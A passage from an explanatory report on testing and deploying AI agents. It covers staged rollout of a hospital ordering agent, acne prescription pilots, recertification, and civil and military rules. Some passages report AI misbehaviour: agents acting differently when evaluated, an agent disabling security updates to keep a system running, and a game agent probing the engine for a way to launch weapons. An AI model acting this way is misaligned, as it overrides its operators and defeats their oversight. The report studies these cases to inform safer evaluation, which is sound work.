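| Staff can correct a missed order before a ward runs out | The agent should reorder when ten days' supply remains; staff count the shelves weekly; an urgent delivery takes two days | Faster use, or slower deliveries |
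| A forged message can't send money to a stranger | Software outside the model accepts only approved suppliers and caps each order | A criminal who takes over an approved supplier's account |
| Pharmacists notice most of the agent's mistakes | They find 18 of 20 planted errors | Busier shifts, or new staff |

Writing out the argument in the second row reveals a risk that no test of the model would have shown. If the agent misses an order just after a count, staff find out seven days later and receive a delivery on the ninth day, with one day's supply left. But if a winter outbreak raises use by a quarter, ten days' supply lasts only eight, and the ward runs out before the delivery. The hospital could fix this by counting twice a week.

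The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 18 of 20 errors found, the true share of errors caught could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 per cent. An auditor should be able to see that from the document, look up the logs behind each figure and repeat the tests. The hospital should also pay someone outside the project to look for flaws in the argument, because the team that wants to deploy the agent has an incentive to look for support.

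### From silent running to sampled review

The hospital can gather much of this evidence as it extends the agent's authority. Suppose the hospital places 400 routine orders a week and defines a serious error as one that could leave a ward without a medicine or supply the wrong one. It would take seven and a half weeks to place 3,000 orders. If none contains a serious error, the rate of serious errors is probably below one in 1,000, though that limit would be somewhat higher if many of the orders are nearly identical.

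| Stage | Test for entering it | Reason to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs silently beside staff | It passes the replay of past orders and reports a deliberately broken tool | Any attempt to use a tool or supplier outside its list |
| It recommends and staff order | 3,000 silent orders without a serious error | Staff miss more than two of 20 planted errors |
| It orders after approval | Staff find at least 18 of 20 planted errors | Approvals become too quick for anyone to have read the order |
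| It orders alone and staff review a sample | 3,000 draft orders without a serious error before correction | One serious error, or stock below the safe level |

In the silent stage, pharmacists work as usual while the agent's orders go into a log that the staff can't see. This keeps the comparison fair because the agent can't influence the pharmacists' decisions. Where the agent and a pharmacist disagree, a third person should judge which order was better without knowing who wrote it. Assuming the staff's order is correct would penalize the agent whenever its order was better.

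Silent running has a serious limitation because the agent starts each morning from shelves that competent staff have stocked, so its mistakes never build up. If it ordered slightly too little every time, the log would contain hundreds of small differences, but nobody would see an empty shelf. The hospital should therefore also run a simulation in which the agent's own orders determine the next day's stock.

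Once the agent starts recommending quantities, the hospital can measure automation bias among its pharmacists. For a random tenth of orders, pharmacists write down a quantity before they see the agent's suggestion. If their errors match the agent's much more often on the other orders, where they see the suggestion first, they are deferring to it. This is Tao's comparison between groups with and without advice, applied to the hospital's own staff and orders.

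During the approval stage, the hospital must judge whether the agent is ready for the next stage by its drafts, not the corrected orders. Otherwise, a pharmacist who fixes a mistake every day would make the agent look ready to work alone. The hospital should also rotate approvers, since results from a single unusually good one would overstate how many mistakes others will catch.

Sampling saves the most labour but detects problems slowly. Suppose the agent has started making two serious errors a week. If staff review a random 20 of the 400 orders each week, they have about a 10 per cent weekly chance of seeing at least one of the errors, so the problem could easily last for two months. Reviewing 100 orders raises the chance to 44 per cent. It takes less work to check every unusually large or small order and every order for a medicine that patients can't miss, then take a random sample of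 the rest. The random sample is still necessary because nobody knows in advance what all the errors will look like.

### The same stages for prescriptions

The stages of a rollout can also be based on the number of patients instead of orders. Suppose a health service wants an AI system to issue new prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions after the AI has made them. From then on, they check a weekly sample.

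This schedule starts at approval and has no silent stage, but a narrow scope could make up for much of that. If the AI can choose only from a short list of creams, it can't prescribe an opioid even when it makes serious errors. Most patients who react badly to a cream can stop using it. Acne is also common, so reviewers should be able to collect evidence quickly.

How much the physician learns from reviewing the AI's decisions depends on how rare its errors are. If the physician finds no serious mistake in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent. After 500 clean cases, it could still be 0.6 per cent. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there is only about a 39 per cent chance that the first 500 cases include one. That risk seems acceptable for acne creams but would not be for chemotherapy.

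Patient numbers alone are a poor reason to move to the next stage. Before treating anyone, the health service should also decide how many errors would halt the programme. It should add invented cases with a wrong prescription to the physician's queue, because a physician who approves 100 prescriptions from a good system may have seen no real errors, and those approvals would not show whether the physician was checking.

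### When the model changes

*Institutional Red-Teaming* concludes that certification comes with a duty to recertify, because newer versions of a model may behave differently. At the hospital, a new model should go back to silent running while the old one keeps its authority. Both should receive the same requests, and staff should examine every case where the two models differ.

This is much faster than starting again. The hospital can replay thousands of recorded orders in a day or two and spend the weeks of live running on situations that the records lack. It should also repeat the planted-error test, because a new model may make mistakes that pharmacists have not learned to spot. The hospital should do the same after changing the instructions or tools, though presumably not after a trivial change such as correcting a spelling in a menu.

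The hospital's contract has to make this possible. If the supplier can replace the model overnight, or retire the old version with a week's notice, the hospital needs enough trained staff to take over the ordering while it tests the new one. In the 30 days that the US Department of War allows for deploying a new model, the hospital would collect about 1,700 orders, enough to show that the rate of serious errors is below roughly 0.2 per cent. A unit that advises on international crises might not collect any real cases in that time.

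### Decisions that come once and can't be undone

Staged rollout works for medicine orders because they are frequent and their results appear within days, while there is still time to correct mistakes. When decisions are rare, the stages produce almost no evidence. If a country faces a nuclear crisis once every five years, 3,000 crises would take 15,000 years. An AI adviser could run silently for the length of a career and log only a handful of crises, and officials might still disagree about whether its advice was right.

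Replaying old crises helps less than replaying old orders, because models' training data probably includes how the famous crises ended. Simulated crises can supply more cases, but the evidence they provide is limited by how realistic they are. Officials can still use simulations to practise refusing bad advice, which may be the most valuable thing to rehearse.

Rare events also occur in tasks that an agent does often. The ordering agent could handle 50,000 orders well, but that record would be almost irrelevant in a national shortage, when every hospital is trying to buy the same antibiotic. The safety case should therefore require the harness to hand the work back to staff when demand or prices leave the range that the tests covered.

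In *Risking Escalation for the Sake of Efficiency* (2024), an article for the Carnegie Council, Lamparth argues that military decisions need guarantees about how a model will behave, which current methods can't provide. A model trained to prefer peace might still escalate if its input contains a few words of gibberish. He doubts that human oversight makes up for the lack of guarantees, since people rely too much on AI recommendations. He calls for a treaty to postpone the use of language models in military decisions.

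No general or minister comes with a guarantee either, so nobody could meet this standard if officials applied it evenly. It would also rule out useful work such as translating intercepted messages, which someone else can check. But Lamparth's argument is persuasive where a single mistake could start a war and nobody would have time to correct it. Jensen and colleagues do not support using language models to make nuclear decisions, and point out that the models may still shape the information that reaches the people making those decisions.

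The hospital case suggests a rough test: gradual rollout can work only where people can notice and repair an error before the harm becomes permanent. For a missed order, noticing and repair took nine days, and the harm would have become permanent after ten. For a boarding party on its way to a Chinese ship, the time available was the planes' remaining flight time. A missile launch can't be repaired, so any check has to come before the decision, from people who have had enough time and separate evidence to reach their own view.

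## What do laws and official guidance require before deployment?

A hospital that tests its own ordering agent can usually choose the tests, the pass mark and the person who signs off. Laws limit these choices for some uses of AI, and official guidance is meant to influence them for many others. The main civil and military rules mostly prescribe a process for deciding whether to deploy, and none sets a maximum failure rate for agents.

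### High-risk uses in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI mainly by what people use it for, so it has no separate category for agents. It places heavy duties on uses it classes as high-risk, which according to National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. Luna, the agent that recommended dismissing a San Francisco shop worker, would probably count as high-risk if it managed staff in an EU country, but an agent that only reordered the shop's stock probably would not.

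Companies don't have to meet these duties yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties were due to start, and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Cobalt, another law firm, explains that the technical standards, the assessment system and the European Commission's guidelines were still unfinished. Other parts of the Act already apply, including a requirement that organisations support their staff's understanding of AI, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

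Once the duties apply, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, will have to test it before release. Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. The provider therefore has to choose a pass mark before it sees the results. The Act doesn't specify the number, but a regulator could object to one that was too lax for that purpose.

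Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on its output), disregard that output and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most other stand-alone high-risk uses, the provider checks its own compliance, without advance approval from an authority.

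A simulation could count as evidence if it suited the agent's intended purpose. For a recruitment agent, a simulated hiring round with invented applicants might qualify, but a game of Civilization VI would provide very little evidence. The Act also allows trials in real-world conditions before release, usually with the participants' informed consent.

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could deploy an AI adviser for crises without meeting the Act's requirements, but a bank using a similar model to assess loan applications would have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems.

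### What US agencies have to do

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies run, set the main civilian rules in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. OMB calls a use of AI high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. It presumes that many uses are high-impact, including traffic control, patient diagnosis, parole decisions and eligibility for benefits. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees it, so an agent that only makes recommendations may still face the stricter rules for high-impact uses.

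For a high-impact use, an agency has to complete several steps before deployment:

- It tests the system in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes". If it can't inspect the model, it can query the service and study the answers.
- It writes an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and possible harms, and compares the expected benefits with the way the agency works now.
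- Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment and records any concerns.
- An official signs to accept the risk.

After deployment, the agency must keep monitoring the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human. It must also schedule reassessments after significant changes, which would include switching to a new model that makes earlier evaluations misleading. If a high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using it. Agencies had a year to comply, until April 2026.

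Games could contribute to the first step, but a score alone would not be enough. An agency could test a benefits agent on invented claims, then compare its errors with those it makes on past claims whose correct outcomes the agency already knows. OMB also tells agencies to check that suppliers have not trained their systems on the test data. This is a good precaution with published games, because Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the paper behind the vending-machine simulation while running it.

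A separate OMB memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their rules for buying language models. Suppliers have to provide an acceptable use policy and benchmark scores for accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Those scores describe a model, so an agency that builds an agent still has to test the model in its own harness.

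### How an agency can avoid the stricter rules

Whether a use counts as high-impact depends largely on what "principal basis" means. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes screening people before employment. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside this category. The two positions are compatible if a recruiter makes the decision mainly on other grounds. In Tao's nuclear experiment, though, people followed advice that was based entirely on indicators they could see for themselves. An agency that relies on this distinction should measure how often its recruiters depart from the AI's assessment.

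OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and the agency still follows the practices where practicable. The officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer has to renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency normally has to publish a summary. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices, although OMB encourages them to.

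The Department of Homeland Security has gone further. A directive that took effect in September lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including bans on particular uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that waivers need no independent review and never expire. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so waivers of OMB's minimum practices presumably still need yearly renewal. The department's additional bans seem to have less protection.

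Some officials think the process already demands too much of their staff. Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wants agents to do the work and report back, but with minimal access and continuous monitoring of the network. A Customs and Border Protection official at the same event supported human oversight.

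Rojas has a point, since rushed approvers add little protection. But limiting an agent's access prevents only some kinds of error. If the agent has permission to reject farm grants, a network monitor won't flag a mistaken rejection. A short-staffed department could keep human review for rejections and let the agent handle reminders and missing forms.

### Advice written specifically for agents

Singapore published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It covers four areas: limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. It recommends a gradual rollout and human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends testing the whole workflow, including whether the agent calls its tools correctly and follows policy, and not only its final answer. In the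 Civilization VI games, this kind of testing found missed checks that were not visible in the final scores.

Six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on 1 May, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task is worth doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

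The agencies explicitly recommend that developers try agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment, before real use. They advise simulating attacks and failures, and testing the agent at different levels of autonomy, with different tools, and with and without other agents. They also recommend taking the best of several attempts to find the full range of what an agent can do. This is sensible when looking for dangerous skills, but it would make an agent seem more reliable than it is.

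The agencies place little trust in good evaluation results. Small changes in wording can alter the results of existing security evaluations, which only partly reflect real conditions, and the agencies conclude that these gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Agents may also behave differently when someone is evaluating them. The agencies therefore want human approval before high-impact actions, and want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need it. In one of their examples, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible disables security updates because they require a restart. That agent might never ask for approval if it could decide for itself which actions were risky.

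The advice to stick to low-risk tasks is stricter than current practice. One of the six agencies, the National Security Agency, belongs to the US Department of War, whose Agent Network gives commanders options for targets. The guidance isn't binding, and the agencies acknowledge in its introduction that agents already operate in defence. In later advice, from July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends starting with low-risk work "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". The agencies give no figure for how well an agent must perform before its role expands.

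### Weapons, and the software that suggests targets

The US military's main rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive first issued in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but a person doesn't have to approve every shot.

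Testing must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and try to defeat it. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it should stop or ask for instructions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* adds that commanders and operators need training on the weapon's limits, and that its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand.

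Strategy games match one of these requirements better than most AI tests because their opponents adapt. They could help testers find weaknesses early, such as a tendency to keep falling for the same feint. But a board game or a written crisis scenario doesn't reproduce jammed radios, broken sensors or exhausted operators, so it can't replace trials of the actual weapon.

The Department of Defense requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons twice, before development and before deployment. Several kinds are exempt, including some systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. After the department revised the policy in 2023, the outlet reported that no weapon was known to have been required to go through the review.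 Either no proposal had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review for those that did.

An agent that recommends targets and leaves the strike to a person falls outside this definition of an autonomous weapon, so the senior review presumably doesn't apply to Agent Network. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. The case for covering the software is strong, because a wrong entry in a target list can kill the same people whether a missile or an officer acts on it. But a definition so broad that a program for scheduling fuel deliveries had to pass the same review would cause other problems.

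The rules are also changing, in line with the January 2026 defence AI strategy's emphasis on speed. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update the weapons directive within 90 days and review it every year. One stated aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The deadline was 3 September, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check for a revision.

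Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the department how it would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgement. Supporters of a yearly review can reasonably answer that a directive written for missiles and drones may fit language models badly. Changing what the tests cover, while still requiring systems to pass them, could address both concerns. Meanwhile, the department is building a command to use such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for the command two months after the secretary proposed it.

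### Promises about nuclear weapons

Scale AI and CSIS count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having promised human control over nuclear weapons, but the promises differ in how much they cover. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use the weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review had gone further, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision.

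Under the narrower promise, a model could assess the warning data, rank the options and draft the recommendation, as long as a leader made the choice. Because the American wording includes "informing" the decision, a person must also take part in the critical steps before the choice. This doesn't guarantee independent advice, since an analyst who passes on a model's assessment unchecked still counts as taking part.

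These are political commitments about who decides, and they don't require any test of the software. For testing AI advisers on questions without a correct answer, Scale AI recommends repeating each prompt, shuffling the options, varying the country and the wording, and reporting each subject separately. It warns that following all these practices would not show that a model is ready to inform national-security decisions. A good benchmark result could therefore help officials choose what to test next, but it wouldn't justify using the model in a crisis.

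### What the developers allow

A buyer also has to follow the developer's rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbade customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas such as medicine, law, credit, employment and national security. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review outputs in fields such as law and healthcare before they reached consumers. Neither policy required evidence that the reviewer catches mistakes.

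Governments can negotiate different terms. The January defence strategy required officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, which would leave developers unable to veto particular military uses. In February, Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the defence department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. The department argued that elected governments and the law, not suppliers, should decide what the armed forces may do. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

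The department's argument is about authority, while Anthropic's is partly about evidence. Both could be right, because a government may be entitled to make the decision and still make it badly. Suppliers often know more than their customers about how their models fail, which is a good reason to require them to share their test results, whoever has the final say.

THE Journal reported in September that Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which sets rules for the models themselves, ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Such a code might have required the Civilization VI agent to stop probing the game engine for a way to launch its weapons, depending on what its instructions allowed.

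Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revision is meant to guide development from 2027. The draft is therefore evidence only of what the company wants its models to do. A buyer would still have to make a tool fail on purpose to see whether an agent follows the rule.

### A process or a number?

| Rules | Testing before use | Who accepts the risk | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
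| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Against thresholds the provider sets in advance | Usually the provider, then the organisation using it | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| OMB's M-25-21, high-impact uses | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes | An agency official, after internal review | Compliance deadline passed in April 2026 |
| Singapore's framework | Whole workflows, policies and tool use | The organisation | Voluntary |
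| Joint cyber-security guidance | Sandboxes, simulations and simulated attacks | The organisation | Advisory |
| US weapons directive | Realistic trials against adapting opponents | Senior officials, for some autonomous weapons | Update ordered in June 2026 |

Some of these rules contain numbers, but none of those numbers sets an acceptable error rate. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which is a measure of the model's scale. Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions, which Becker's Hospital Review reported in October, comes closer because it relaxes a physician's checks after set numbers of patients. Those numbers determine only how much checking the physician does.

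Critics of rules that only prescribe a process worry that an organisation can complete every step and still approve a bad system. Under OMB's rules, an official could approve an agent that wrongly rejects one benefit claim in 50, if the paperwork disclosed that error rate. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center told FedScoop that any competent chief AI officer could put together a justification for a waiver. Khlaaf and Myers West propose that elected representatives and regulators decide how much harm is acceptable, which would take that decision away from the organisation that benefits from the agent.

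A single legal limit on error rates would be hard to set, however, because the tolerable rate depends on how much harm an error would do. The limit would also be only as reliable as the tests used to measure errors, and the cyber-security agencies consider those tests unreliable. In foreign policy, where the results of a decision may take years to appear, Pozniak and Sania recommend checking the steps by which a system reaches its advice. They suggest giving auditors protected access and invented scenarios, so that outsiders can examine a system without seeing state secrets.

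The EU's approach is a reasonable compromise for frequent decisions. The provider, which knows the job, sets the threshold but must do so before testing and be ready to defend it. However, the provider has an incentive to pick a threshold its system can already meet. The unfinished EU standards could reduce that problem by requiring providers to show how they derived the threshold from the harm an error would cause, and how many independent trials support it. Before testing an agent, a benefits agency could already publish the highest rate of wrongful rejections it will accept.
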